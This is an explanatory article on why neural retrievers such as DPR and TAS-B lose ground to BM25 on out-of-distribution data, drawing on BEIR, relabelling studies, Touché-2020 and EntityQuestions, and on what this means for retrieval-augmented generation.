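# Out-of-distribution failure of neural retrievers and its effect on retrieval-augmented generation

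## How does neural retrieval work, and what is out of distribution for it?

A neural retriever uses a neural network to rank the texts in a collection by their relevance to a query. Unlike keyword search, it has to be trained on example pairs of questions and passages. Search engines, question-answering systems and chat assistants use neural retrievers to pick a handful of texts out of millions. A neural retriever often ranks texts worse than its scores on familiar data would suggest when the questions, documents or tasks are *out of distribution*, meaning that they differ from its training pairs.

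The problem also affects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model, the generator, answers from retrieved texts. If the retriever ranks the only useful passage 300th and the system passes on only the first ten, the generator has to answer from what it learned in training or from ten unhelpful passages.

### One question, from collection to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One passage that answers it is about the actor Sala Baker, who played the villain Sauron in the films.

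A neural retrieval system does most of its work before it receives a question. Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables and infoboxes, and split the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each preceded by its article's title. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, point out that this kind of fixed-length splitting, or *chunking*, can cut a sentence in two and separate a passage from its context. Some systems therefore let neighbouring chunks overlap, split at headings or changes of topic, or put a short explanation before each chunk. Leaving documents whole also causes problems, because the one fact needed to answer a question is hard to find in a long document on many themes.

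The system then builds an index. Keyword search uses an *inverted index*, which lists the passages that contain each word. A dense retriever's index stores one vector per passage. When a question comes in, the retriever scores passages against it and returns the best *k*. Karpukhin and colleagues usually set *k* between 20 and 100.

The last step belongs to the generator. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, joined the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. Their system joins the question $x$ to each retrieved passage $z$ in turn, computes how probable an answer $y$ is given that passage, and adds up the results, weighting each passage by the retriever's probability for it:

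$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_{\text{retriever}}(z \mid x)\; p_{\text{generator}}(y \mid x, z)$$

Most RAG systems today skip the weighting and paste the top *k* passages into one prompt. Either way, the generator receives only those *k* passages, so if the Sala Baker passage ranks *k* + 1, it has no influence on the answer. The generator may still answer "Sauron" because its parameters hold a good deal of film trivia, but it can't rely on them for questions about a company's internal documents or last week's news.

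### Ranking by shared words: BM25

The standard word-matching formula is BM25. Several versions are in circulation; Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives the one from the search library Lucene. For a query $Q$ with words $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and a document $D$ from a collection $C$, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D) = \sum_{i} \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{\text{TF}(q_i,D)}{\text{TF}(q_i,D) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L_{avg}}\right)}$$

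$$\text{IDF}(q_i) = \ln\left(\frac{|C| - \text{DF}(q_i) + 0.5}{\text{DF}(q_i)+0.5} + 1\right)$$

Here TF is the number of times the word occurs in the document, DF is the number of documents that contain it, $|C|$ is the number of documents in the collection, $|D|$ is the document's length and $L_{avg}$ is the average document length. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.69, and a word that occurs in only 100 has a weight of about 12.3.

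The parameter $k_1$ controls how quickly the benefit of repeating a word diminishes. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a document of average length, the fraction is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten, and it never reaches 1. At $k_1 = 0$, only whether the word appears would matter; a very large $k_1$ makes the score grow almost in proportion to the count. The parameter $b$ sets how strongly the formula corrects for length, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). With $b = 0.75$, a single occurrence in a document twice the average length yields 0.32 instead of 0.45, on the reasoning that a long text will contain any given word more often by chance. Lù gives a recommended range of 1.2 to 2 for $k_1$, usually with $b = 0.75$, though retrieval researchers often use $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$.

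BM25 struggles with the example question because the Sala Baker passage contains "villain" instead of "bad guy", so "bad" and "guy" add nothing to its score. This problem is known as the *lexical gap* or vocabulary mismatch. "Lord" and "rings" do raise the passage's score, but they also raise the score of every other passage about the films.

Apart from two parameters set by hand, every number in the BM25 formula comes from counts in the collection being searched. If that collection is a set of legal contracts, the word weights come from those contracts, with no training.

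### Ranking by learned vectors

A dense retriever closes the lexical gap by turning texts into vectors, so that "bad guy" and "villain" can land near each other. Karpukhin and colleagues call theirs the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). It has two encoders, $E_Q$ for questions and $E_P$ for passages, both copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 to read text, not to write it. Each encoder outputs a vector of 768 numbers, and the similarity of a question and a passage is the dot product of their vectors:

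$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

The network encodes the question and each passage separately, so that the system can encode all 21 million passages once, in advance, and run the network only on the question when it arrives. The system then searches for the passage vectors with the largest dot products with the question vector. Software libraries do this search fast, often approximately.

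BERT as it comes does not produce vectors whose dot products track relevance, so the encoders need training. Each training example has a question $q$, a passage $p^+$ that answers it (the *positive*), and $n$ passages $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_n$ that supposedly do not (the *negatives*). The *contrastive loss* is the negative log of the share that the positive gets when all of them compete:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

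Suppose the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0. The positive's share is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the stronger negative also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.76, and training pushes its score and the positive's apart. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the loss, which depends only on how passages compare with each other for a given question. The choice of negatives therefore determines which distinctions the encoders learn.

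DPR takes most of its negatives from the training batch. With 128 questions in a batch, each question's positive also serves as a negative for the other 127, with almost no extra computation. These *in-batch negatives* are mostly easy to rule out because they usually concern unrelated topics, such as tobacco advertising when the question is about Sauron. So Karpukhin and colleagues added one *hard negative* for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks high but that does not contain the answer. A later method, ANCE, searches the collection with the partly trained retriever and uses the wrong passages it ranks highest, so the negatives get harder as the model improves. Shah and colleagues note that all such mining risks selecting good answers that nobody labelled, in which case training pushes a correct passage away from its question.

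Encoders have grown larger since about 2023. LLM-based retrievers replace BERT with a large generative model such as Mistral or Qwen. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) explains that these models read from left to right, so developers typically use the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word), the only one computed from the whole text. Many also put a sentence describing the task before the query. Scoring works as in DPR, with one vector per text and a dot product or cosine between them.

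### Three other designs

Learned sparse retrievers keep the inverted index but use a neural network to set the word weights. In SPLADE, the best-known example, BERT assigns a weight to every word in its vocabulary, including words absent from the text, so a passage containing "villain" can also receive some weight for "bad". *Latent Terms* (2026) describes this as weighting and expansion in a single model. To keep the index small, a penalty during training drives most weights to zero and is strongest for words that appear in many texts (*Understanding Wacky Weights*, 2026).

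Late-interaction retrievers, typified by ColBERT, keep one vector per token instead of one per text. To score a passage, the system finds the most similar passage token for each query token and adds up these similarity scores. It can still encode passages in advance, but it has to store many more vectors.

A reranker, or *cross-encoder*, reads the query and a candidate text together as one sequence, so every query word can interact with every word of the text, and outputs a single relevance score. Because it reads them together, it cannot encode texts in advance, and scoring a whole collection would take one run of the network per text for each query. Systems therefore apply it only to the first results of a faster retriever, so it cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

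### How to score a ranking

Two measures recur throughout the literature. *Recall@k* is the share of a query's relevant texts that appear among the first *k* results, averaged over queries. If a query has four relevant texts and three are in the top 100, its recall@100 is 0.75. The order within the top *k* doesn't matter. Recall@k is misleading when there are more than *k* relevant texts. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) point out in *BEIR* that even a perfect system could reach a recall@100 of only 0.2 on a query with 500 relevant texts, so in such cases they divide by *k* instead of by the number of relevant texts. Karpukhin and colleagues report a looser measure, *top-k accuracy*, which is the fraction of questions for which at least one of the first *k* passages contains the answer string, whether or not the passage supports the answer.

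*nDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does take order into account. Each of the first ten results contributes its relevance grade, discounted by rank, and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{r=1}^{10} \frac{rel_r}{\log_2(r+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{ideal DCG@10}}$$

If a query has one relevant text, of grade 1, the ideal ranking puts it first and scores $1/\log_2 2 = 1$. If the text is at rank 3, the score is $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$; at rank 10 it is about 0.29, and at rank 11 it is 0. If there are two relevant texts, at ranks 1 and 4, the sum is 1 + 0.43 and the ideal sum is 1 + 0.63, which gives a score of 0.88. Authors often multiply scores by 100 and call the units "points". Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for their benchmark because it works for both yes-or-no and graded labels.

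Recall@20 better suits RAG when the generator reads twenty passages, because it may not matter whether the good one is ranked second or ninth. nDCG@10 suits a person reading down a list, or a system that passes on very few texts. Missing labels affect both measures, since a relevant text that nobody marked counts as a mistake.

### The usual training sets

Most of the retrievers in this literature learned what "relevant" means from one or both of two collections.

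Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built Microsoft's MS MARCO dataset from 1,010,916 questions in the logs of the search engine Bing, using a classifier to remove queries that were not questions. Ordinary users wrote the questions, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". For each question, Bing supplied about ten passages from web pages. Paid editors wrote an answer from these and marked the passages they had used, and those marks became the relevance labels. The collection has 8,841,823 passages. The training set that most developers use has 532,761 question-passage pairs, and Thakur and colleagues report that its queries average about six words and its passages about 56.

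Bajaj and colleagues did not ask editors to mark every useful passage in MS MARCO, and they call the annotation incomplete. Most questions have exactly one labelled passage among 8.8 million. The collection is also an unusual sample of the web. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) stresses that it contains only passages that Bing found for the dataset's own questions. Real collections also contain plenty of text that nobody has ever asked about.

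Natural Questions is Google's counterpart. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, started from queries of eight words or more that several users had typed into Google within a short period, such as "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". They kept those with a Wikipedia page in the top five results. An annotator first judged whether the question was a clear request for a fact, and labelled opinion-seeking and ambiguous ones as bad. For good questions, the annotator then marked the part of the page that contained the answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer within it if there was one. Annotators marked a passage for 49% of the examples; the rest, including the bad questions, stay in the dataset without one. The public training set has 307,373 examples. Karpukhin and colleagues matched the marked paragraphs to their 100-word blocks, which left 58,880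 questions for training DPR.

In both sets, the people asking the questions had not seen the answers. For SQuAD, another popular question set, annotators wrote questions while looking at the passage and so reused many of its words. But both sets also passed through a commercial search engine before anyone labelled them, and both treat a text as relevant if it contains the answer to a short, mostly factual question in English. A retriever trained on them has seen hundreds of thousands of examples of this kind of relevance and, unless its developers add other data, no examples of any other kind.

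### Five ways to leave the distribution

A retrieval test consists of queries, a collection of texts, and a rule for deciding which texts are relevant to which query. *On the Robustness of Generative Retrieval Models* (2023) treats all three as drawn from one distribution in training, and treats a test as out of distribution when its examples are drawn from another. If both come from the same distribution (the i.i.d. case, for *independent and identically distributed*), training and test examples differ only by chance. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) remarks that research on neural retrieval was long limited to that case. The training and test distributions can differ in at least five ways.

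- *Subject and vocabulary.* The texts deal with matters, and use words, that are rare in the training pairs. A retriever trained on questions like "what fruit is native to australia" receives "What is the effect of HMGB2 loss on CTCF clustering".
- *Task.* The rule for relevance changes. In the dataset ArguAna the query is an argument, and the relevant text is the best argument *against* it.
- *Form of query.* The request comes in an unfamiliar shape. Where the training set has short questions, a user pastes in the title of a scientific paper.
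- *Entities.* The question pattern is familiar but the name is new. "Where was ... born?" is easy to recognise; the second-division footballer in the gap appears in no training pair.
- *Language.* Someone puts a question in Swahili to a retriever whose training pairs are all English.

Task shift differs from the other shifts because it changes what counts as a relevant passage. A model that could perfectly judge whether a passage answers a question would still rank correctly when the query involves a new subject or name. It would fail on ArguAna, where the relevant passage argues against the query, because the query doesn't indicate that a counterargument is wanted. Some information about the task has to come from outside the query, which is one reason LLM-based retrievers take written instructions.

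Other papers classify these shifts differently. *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes query variations, unseen query types, unseen tasks, and *corpus expansion*, where new documents join the collection after training. Corpus expansion happens every day in a news archive and, in the terms above, mostly brings new subjects and new entities. Li and colleagues sort 30 datasets by task, query type and source of the texts. No classification separates the shifts cleanly, because they tend to occur together. The HMGB2 question brings both new vocabulary and new names. ArguAna changes both the task and the form of the query, which averages 193 words there against six in MS MARCO, so a poor score on ArguAna does not by itself show which change caused it.

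Distance from the training data is also a matter of degree. For vocabulary it is easy to put a number on it. Thakur and colleagues compare two datasets $S$ and $T$ through the relative frequency of each word $w$ in them:

$$J(S,T) = \frac{\sum_w \min(S_w, T_w)}{\sum_w \max(S_w, T_w)}$$

The value is 1 when both datasets use each word at the same rate and 0 when they share no words. It doesn't measure how similar their tasks are, so two datasets built on the same Wikipedia articles could score as very similar even if the task is to find answers in one and evidence against a claim in the other.

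Papers often use *zero-shot* and "out of distribution" interchangeably, but they mean different things. A test is zero-shot when the model has seen none of the dataset's training examples, whereas "out of distribution" describes how the test data differ from the training data. When a retriever trained on MS MARCO is tested on Natural Questions, the test is zero-shot but the shift is mild, because both datasets contain factual questions from search-engine users, though Natural Questions uses Wikipedia rather than the wider web. If the same retriever is tested on MS MARCO's own questions with typing errors added, the test is not zero-shot, but the form of the queries is out of distribution. A high zero-shot score can therefore mean either that a retriever copes well with unfamiliar data or that the data were not very unfamiliar.

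## How large was the gap when it was first measured?

In 2020 dense retrieval looked like a clear improvement on BM25. Karpukhin and colleagues tested DPR on five sets of questions, all with answers in the same 21 million Wikipedia passages: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions from the web), WebQuestions (from Google's query suggestions), CuratedTREC (from question-answering contests and the web) and SQuAD. They trained one DPR model on each set, then another on all the sets except SQuAD, which they left out because its questions cover only about 500 Wikipedia articles.

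The BM25 scores in the original DPR comparison were too low. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) reran the comparison with the released DPR models in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*. Their DPR scores matched the originals almost exactly, but their BM25 scores were higher than the original BM25 scores on every dataset, by nearly seven points on average. They couldn't find the cause because the code for the original BM25 runs was not public. The table gives top-20 accuracy as a percentage of questions.

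| Question set | DPR trained on that set | DPR trained on four sets, without SQuAD | BM25, original | BM25, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.4 | 79.4 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.4 | 78.8 | 66.9 | 76.4 |
| WebQuestions | 73.2 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| CuratedTREC | 79.8 | 89.1 | 70.9 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD | 63.2 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 71.1 |

The shared DPR is still ahead on all four of its training sets, but its lead on TriviaQA shrinks from 12 points to about 2.5.

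SQuAD is the exception, with BM25 outperforming even a DPR trained on it. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is because SQuAD's questions share many words with their passages and its training examples come from so few articles. The shared DPR, which was not trained on SQuAD questions, scores 11.6 points lower than the SQuAD-trained DPR. That drop is a better estimate of the effect of unfamiliar questions than the gap between DPR and BM25, since the word overlap in SQuAD helps BM25 regardless of DPR's training data.

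Karpukhin and colleagues also ran a transfer test and were optimistic about the results. A DPR trained only on Natural Questions scored 69.9 on WebQuestions and 86.3 on CuratedTREC, three to five points below the best DPR for each set and about 15 above their BM25. Its lead over the replicated BM25 is smaller, at 7.5 and 5.6 points. The shift was also mild, because all three sets consist of short factual questions about Wikipedia. A year later, *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reported that the same kind of model scored 49.7 on simple questions about less famous people and places, while BM25 scored 72.0.

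### BEIR: 18 datasets, almost no training on them

Thakur and colleagues built BEIR (Benchmarking Information Retrieval) to test how well retrievers perform outside their training data. They collected 18 public English datasets and sorted them into nine tasks.

| Task | Datasets | Query | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical search | TREC-COVID, NFCorpus, BioASQ | health or research question | scientific article |
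| Question answering | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FiQA-2018 | question | passage or post with the answer |
| Tweet retrieval | Signal-1M | news headline | tweet on the same story |
| News retrieval | TREC-NEWS, Robust04 | headline or topic description | news article |
| Argument retrieval | ArguAna, Touché-2020 | argument, or debate question | counterargument, or argument |
| Duplicate questions | CQADupStack, Quora | question | the same question in other words |
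| Entity retrieval | DBPedia | name, keywords or question | summary of a Wikipedia entity |
| Citation prediction | SCIDOCS | paper title | paper that it cites |
| Fact checking | FEVER, Climate-FEVER, SciFact | claim | evidence for or against it |

The collections range from 3,633 documents to almost 15 million. Crowd workers labelled some datasets, experts labelled others, and a few rely on feedback from online communities. Thakur and colleagues wanted a mix of labelling methods so that no single one would bias the whole benchmark.

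In the zero-shot protocol, each trained system is run unchanged on every dataset's test queries and scored by nDCG@10. The average weights all datasets equally and excludes MS MARCO, which serves as the in-domain comparison. DPR's result on Natural Questions is not zero-shot, because its training data included that dataset. DPR is also the only neural system in the group that was not trained on MS MARCO.

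Thakur and colleagues tested ten systems. Three of them use a neural network to modify word matching. DeepCT uses BERT to reweight the words already in a document, and SPARTA learns a sparse vector of word weights. docT5query uses a language model to generate 40 questions that the document might answer, then appends them to the text for BM25 to search. Among the four dense retrievers, TAS-B was trained on scores from a reranker and from ColBERT as well as on labels. GenQ is TAS-B trained further on questions that a model generated from the target collection, so its training included the target's documents but not its real queries. The last system uses a reranker to reorder BM25's first 100 results.

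| System | Family | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO (×100) | Average difference from BM25 on the 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 22.8 | – |
| DeepCT | sparse | 29.6 | −27.9% |
| SPARTA | sparse | 35.1 | −20.3% |
| docT5query | sparse | 33.8 | +1.6% |
| DPR | dense | 17.7 (zero-shot) | −47.7% |
| ANCE | dense | 38.8 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B | dense | 40.8 | −2.8% |
| GenQ | dense | 40.8 | −3.6% |
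| ColBERT | late interaction | 40.1 | +2.5% |
| BM25 + reranker | reranking | 41.3 | +11% |

The percentages are relative to BM25's average of about 42 points, so TAS-B's −2.8% is a deficit of roughly one point. TAS-B leads BM25 by 18 points in-domain, on MS MARCO, but that lead disappears on average across 18 other datasets. DPR did far worse, beating BM25 on only one of the 18, Natural Questions, which it had trained on.

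Results also vary widely around the average. TAS-B beats BM25 on eight datasets and loses on ten. It scores 46.3 to BM25's 32.9 on Natural Questions, and 83.5 to 78.9 on Quora, where the task is to match one short question with another. On BioASQ, which is full of gene and protein names, it loses 38.3 to 46.5. The worst case is Touché-2020, where TAS-B scores 16.2 to BM25's 36.7. The reranker scores only 27.1 there, although it starts from BM25's results.

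### Why rank on MS MARCO did not carry over

SPARTA outperforms docT5query on MS MARCO, but on other datasets it scores 20% below BM25, while docT5query scores slightly above BM25. SPARTA and DeepCT learned how much particular words matter in Bing questions and web passages, and they apply what they learned even to a collection of medical abstracts. docT5query learned from the same data to predict what people might ask about a text. BM25 still sets its word weights from counts in the new collection, so a bad prediction adds some useless words but leaves the original text unchanged.

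Two dense retrievers can perform differently on a new collection for reasons that have little to do with its subject matter. Thakur and colleagues trained two copies of the same small encoder on MS MARCO with identical settings except for the similarity function. One used the dot product and the other used the cosine, which ignores vector length. On TREC-COVID, the dot-product model scored 15.3 points higher. About 42,000 of the 171,000 papers in that collection have a title but no abstract, and the cosine model kept retrieving them. On most of the other datasets, the cosine model did better. MS MARCO has no title-only papers, so a developer choosing between the two models by their MS MARCO scores could not have foreseen this problem.

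TAS-B has the same weakness. Its top-ten results on TREC-COVID have a median length of ten words, compared with 160 for ANCE. TAS-B still does better than ANCE on 14 of the 18 datasets, and Thakur and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its richer training signal.

### Results that nobody had judged

In all these comparisons, the dense retrievers may have found relevant texts and received no credit for them. Nobody can label every document for every query. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) describe the usual compromise, called *pooling*, in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* The organisers run several systems, merge the top results of each into a pool, and have people judge only the pool. Every text outside it counts as irrelevant.

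A retrieved text without a judgment is a *hole*, and it is scored as irrelevant. If a query has many texts labelled relevant and a retriever returns ten relevant texts, but the first three were never in the pool, its nDCG@10 drops from 1 to 0.53. When the pool came from word-matching systems, retrievers that find texts by other means will have more holes. The BioASQ organisers found candidates by term matching, and seven of the eight techniques behind Signal-1M's pool rely on shared words. The two kinds of retriever can have little overlap in what they return. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), which introduced ANCE, reports that on one well-known test set, at most 25% of the texts in dense retrievers' top 100 were also in BM25's top 100.

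Thakur and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels on TREC-COVID. They judged the unlabelled texts in every system's top ten, 980 query-document pairs in all, without knowing which system had returned which text. Before this, 6.4% of BM25's top-ten results had no label, against 14.4% for ANCE and 31.8% for TAS-B. With the new labels, BM25 rose from 65.6 to 66.8. ANCE, a dense retriever that had been almost level with BM25, rose from 65.4 to 73.5 and clearly beat it. TAS-B rose from 48.1 to 55.5 but remained 11 points behind BM25. Missing labels explain about a third of TAS-B's original deficit, and the bare titles probably explain much of the rest.

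TREC-COVID is also one of the better-labelled datasets, with 66,336 judgments for 50 queries. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) lists 339 for SciFact's 300 queries. So the bias could be worse elsewhere, but it doesn't always disadvantage dense retrievers. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) relabelled samples from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and five other question sets. They used two copies of a language model to generate arguments for and against the relevance of each candidate, and people settled the cases where the copies' answers still differed. They found 29,824 relevant passages that the original labels had missed, in addition to the 6,976 already marked.

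BM25 gained more from the new labels than the dense retrievers. The share of queries with at least one relevant passage in its top ten rose from 42% to 65%, while ANCE's rose from 57% to 74%. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since a retriever that already had one labelled hit for a query gains nothing on this measure from a second. Still, ANCE's lead fell from 15 points to 9. If the same holds for MS MARCO alone, the in-domain lead of dense retrievers was somewhat inflated, and its fall from MS MARCO to BEIR looks steeper than it was.

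### Touché-2020, cleaned and relabelled

Touché-2020 remained the hardest case for neural retrievers for years. Its 49 queries are debate questions such as "Should bottled water be banned?", and its collection holds 382,545 arguments from debating websites. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) list 23 neural retrievers with published scores on it, all lower than BM25's. They investigated whether the models or the data caused the low scores.

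Some of the failures came from very short texts that dense retrievers ranked too high. For "Should social security be privatized?", DRAGON+ ranked a post first because its title repeated the query, although its entire text was "Pass". More than half of TAS-B's top-ten results were texts of under 20 words that were not labeled relevant, compared with 0.8% for BM25. MS MARCO has few texts this short, so training on it does little to teach a retriever to reject them.

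Thakur and colleagues then repaired the dataset in two steps. They first removed the titles and deleted every argument of under 20 words, about a fifth of the collection. Few of the deleted arguments were known to be relevant, since 382 of the 429 that had been judged were marked irrelevant. Next they hired people with debating experience to judge the unlabeled arguments in each system's top ten. Even BM25 had no label for 61.6% of its original top-ten results, and TAS-B had none for 77.8%. Of the 1,064 new judgments, 78% were "relevant". The scores are nDCG@10, times 100.

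| Retriever | Family | Original | Titles and short texts removed | New labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 36.7 | 46.7 | 78.5 |
| CITADEL+ | late interaction | 33.9 | 36.2 | 70.3 |
| SPLADEv2 | learned sparse | 27.2 | 32.6 | 67.9 |
| DRAGON+ | dense | 24.9 | 34.0 | 71.8 |
| Contriever | dense | 20.5 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| TAS-B | dense | 16.2 | 30.6 | 68.2 |

Every score roughly doubled or better, with TAS-B rising from 16 to 68, so the original scores were a poor measure of how well these retrievers found arguments. BM25 also gained and still ranks first. Its lead shrank from 20.5 points to 10.3 over TAS-B and from 11.8 to 6.7 over DRAGON+, but grew from 2.8 to 8.2 over CITADEL+, the best neural system on the original data.

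It is less clear why BM25 still wins. Thakur and colleagues suggest document length as a reason. They appended copies of a document to itself and checked whether its score fell, which it should not. BM25 passed this test 99.6% of the time, CITADEL+ 75.3%, SPLADEv2 60.6% and DRAGON+ only 39.2%. This fits with retrievers undervaluing long texts, but length can't be the full explanation, because DRAGON+ scores higher than both CITADEL+ and SPLADEv2 on the cleaned data. The annotators also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and there were only 49 queries.

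### How much of the gap survives

On the two BEIR datasets with new labels, between half and two thirds of TAS-B's deficit is real. ANCE's small deficit on TREC-COVID was an artefact of the original labels.

A dense retriever trained on MS MARCO also trailed BM25 by about three points on TREC-8, a much older test collection whose labels were already thorough. TREC-8 was built in 1999 from newspapers and government documents, and has 86,830 judgments for 50 topics, from pools 100 results deep. Voorhees and colleagues ran new systems on it, including the dense retriever, and had assessors judge 3,842 texts that the old pools had missed. Only 158 were relevant. With the new labels, the dense retriever's mean average precision went from 22.1 to 22.0, and BM25's from 25.2 to 25.0.

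Baselines need the same scrutiny as labels. When Kamalloo and colleagues reproduced the BEIR results in 2023, BM25 scored 41.4 on ArguAna instead of 31.5, which erased most of TAS-B's apparent lead on that dataset. The choice of software can matter even more. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) reports that BM25 scores 65.6 on TREC-COVID in a standard research toolkit but 45.9 in a popular Python package. TAS-B scores 48.1 on that dataset, so someone who used the package would have wrongly concluded that it beats BM25.

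In the reproduction, BM25 averages 42.9 nDCG@10 over all 18 datasets and TAS-B averages 42.4. TAS-B is slightly ahead on recall@100, 59.1 to 57.7, which matters if a reranker will sort the results. Contriever, a dense retriever with extra pretraining on unlabelled text before MS MARCO, reaches 44.8 on nDCG@10, and SPLADE reaches 47.4. A good dense retriever of 2021 therefore roughly matched BM25 on average but trailed it by ten points or more on some collections. Most of the 18-point lead that had made dense retrieval look like a replacement for BM25 disappeared on new data.

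## Why does a retriever trained on one dataset fail on another?

Some researchers look for the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the training questions or the position of a sentence in a passage, and measuring the effect on scores. Others compare existing datasets and look for properties that correlate with low scores. These comparisons are weaker evidence, because a medical collection differs from Bing's web passages in vocabulary, text length, question form and labelling all at once.

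### Rare names

Sciavolino and colleagues built their dataset, EntityQuestions, from questions that are simple except for the names in them. They took 24 relations, such as place of birth and headquarters, from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote a question template for each. For example, "Where was [E] born?" becomes "Where was Arve Furset born?" They used up to 1,000 facts per relation, each supported by a sentence in Wikipedia. They excluded relations with very few possible answers, such as gender, because these would have made scoring unreliable.

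The retrievers searched the same 21 million Wikipedia passages as in the original DPR tests. The table gives top-20 accuracy (%) for eight relations and the average over all 24.

| Question | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR trained on four sets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
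| Who was [E] created by? | 54.1 | 57.7 | 72.6 |
| Where is the headquarter of [E]? | 70.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Which country is [E] located in? | 64.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |
| Average of 24 relations | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |

The gaps are widest for questions about people. For the Furset question, DPR's first three passages were about three other people with Scandinavian names: Gard Agdi, a figure from Norse legend; Yrsa, a girl named after a dog; and a sailor known as Arvid Noe. For "Who was Veep created by?", two of the top three passages were about Beep the Meep, an alien from the *Doctor Who* comics.

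BM25 copes with such questions because of the weight it gives to rare words. Suppose that 12 of the 21,015,324 passages contain "Furset" and 2.1 million contain "born". The IDF formula then gives

$$\text{IDF}(\text{Furset}) = \ln\left(\frac{21{,}015{,}324 - 12 + 0.5}{12 + 0.5} + 1\right) \approx 14.3$$

$$\text{IDF}(\text{born}) = \ln\left(\frac{21{,}015{,}324 - 2{,}100{,}000 + 0.5}{2{,}100{,}000 + 0.5} + 1\right) \approx 2.3$$

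With $k_1 = 1.2$, one occurrence of "Furset" in a passage of average length adds 14.3 × 0.45, or about 6.5, to the score. "Born" adds at most 2.3, however often a passage repeats it. If we ignore the other words, an average-length passage that mentions Furset once will outrank every passage that contains "born" but not "Furset".

A dense encoder has no equivalent of this weight. It turns the whole question into one vector, and how much the name affects that vector depends on what the encoder learned in training. *Neural Models for Information Retrieval* (2017) noted before DPR that a model that matches texts in an embedding space is unlikely to represent a rare term well.

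Sciavolino and colleagues tested whether rarity itself mattered by sorting entities into eight groups according to how many Wikipedia links pointed to them. DPR did well on the most linked entities and got worse quickly as the links became fewer, while BM25's accuracy depended much less on the number of links. Within a group, DPR also generally did better on entities that occurred in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones. The relationship between links and accuracy is a correlation, and well-known entities differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as being likely to have more passages that contain facts about them. But extra passages would help BM25 too, so they probably explain only a small part of DPR's decline.

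### What extra training did and did not repair

The stronger evidence comes from retraining. For three relations, Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on up to 8,000 facts that shared no words or word pieces with the test facts. They varied the wording of the training questions and which of the two encoders they updated.

| Further training | Place of birth | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
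| None | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Both encoders, same wording as the test | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Both encoders, different wording | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.2 |
| Passage encoder only | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Question encoder only | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25, for comparison | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

After this training, DPR nearly matched BM25 on two relations and beat it on the third, using names that were absent from the training facts. A dense encoder can therefore tell obscure people apart, but before this training DPR had not learned to do so for this kind of question. The likely reason is the choice of negatives. In a batch from Natural Questions, the topic alone is usually enough to distinguish the right passage from the others. In a batch of 24 birthplace questions, the in-batch negatives for each question are passages about 23 other people, so the right passage differs from them mainly in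 the name.

Most of the gain on birthplace questions came from the extra training of the passage encoder. Before that training, the passages that answer these questions lay so close together in the vector space that even a good question vector was not enough to pick out the right one. Afterwards they were more spread out. This fix takes a lot of computation because the whole collection has to be encoded again with the new passage encoder.

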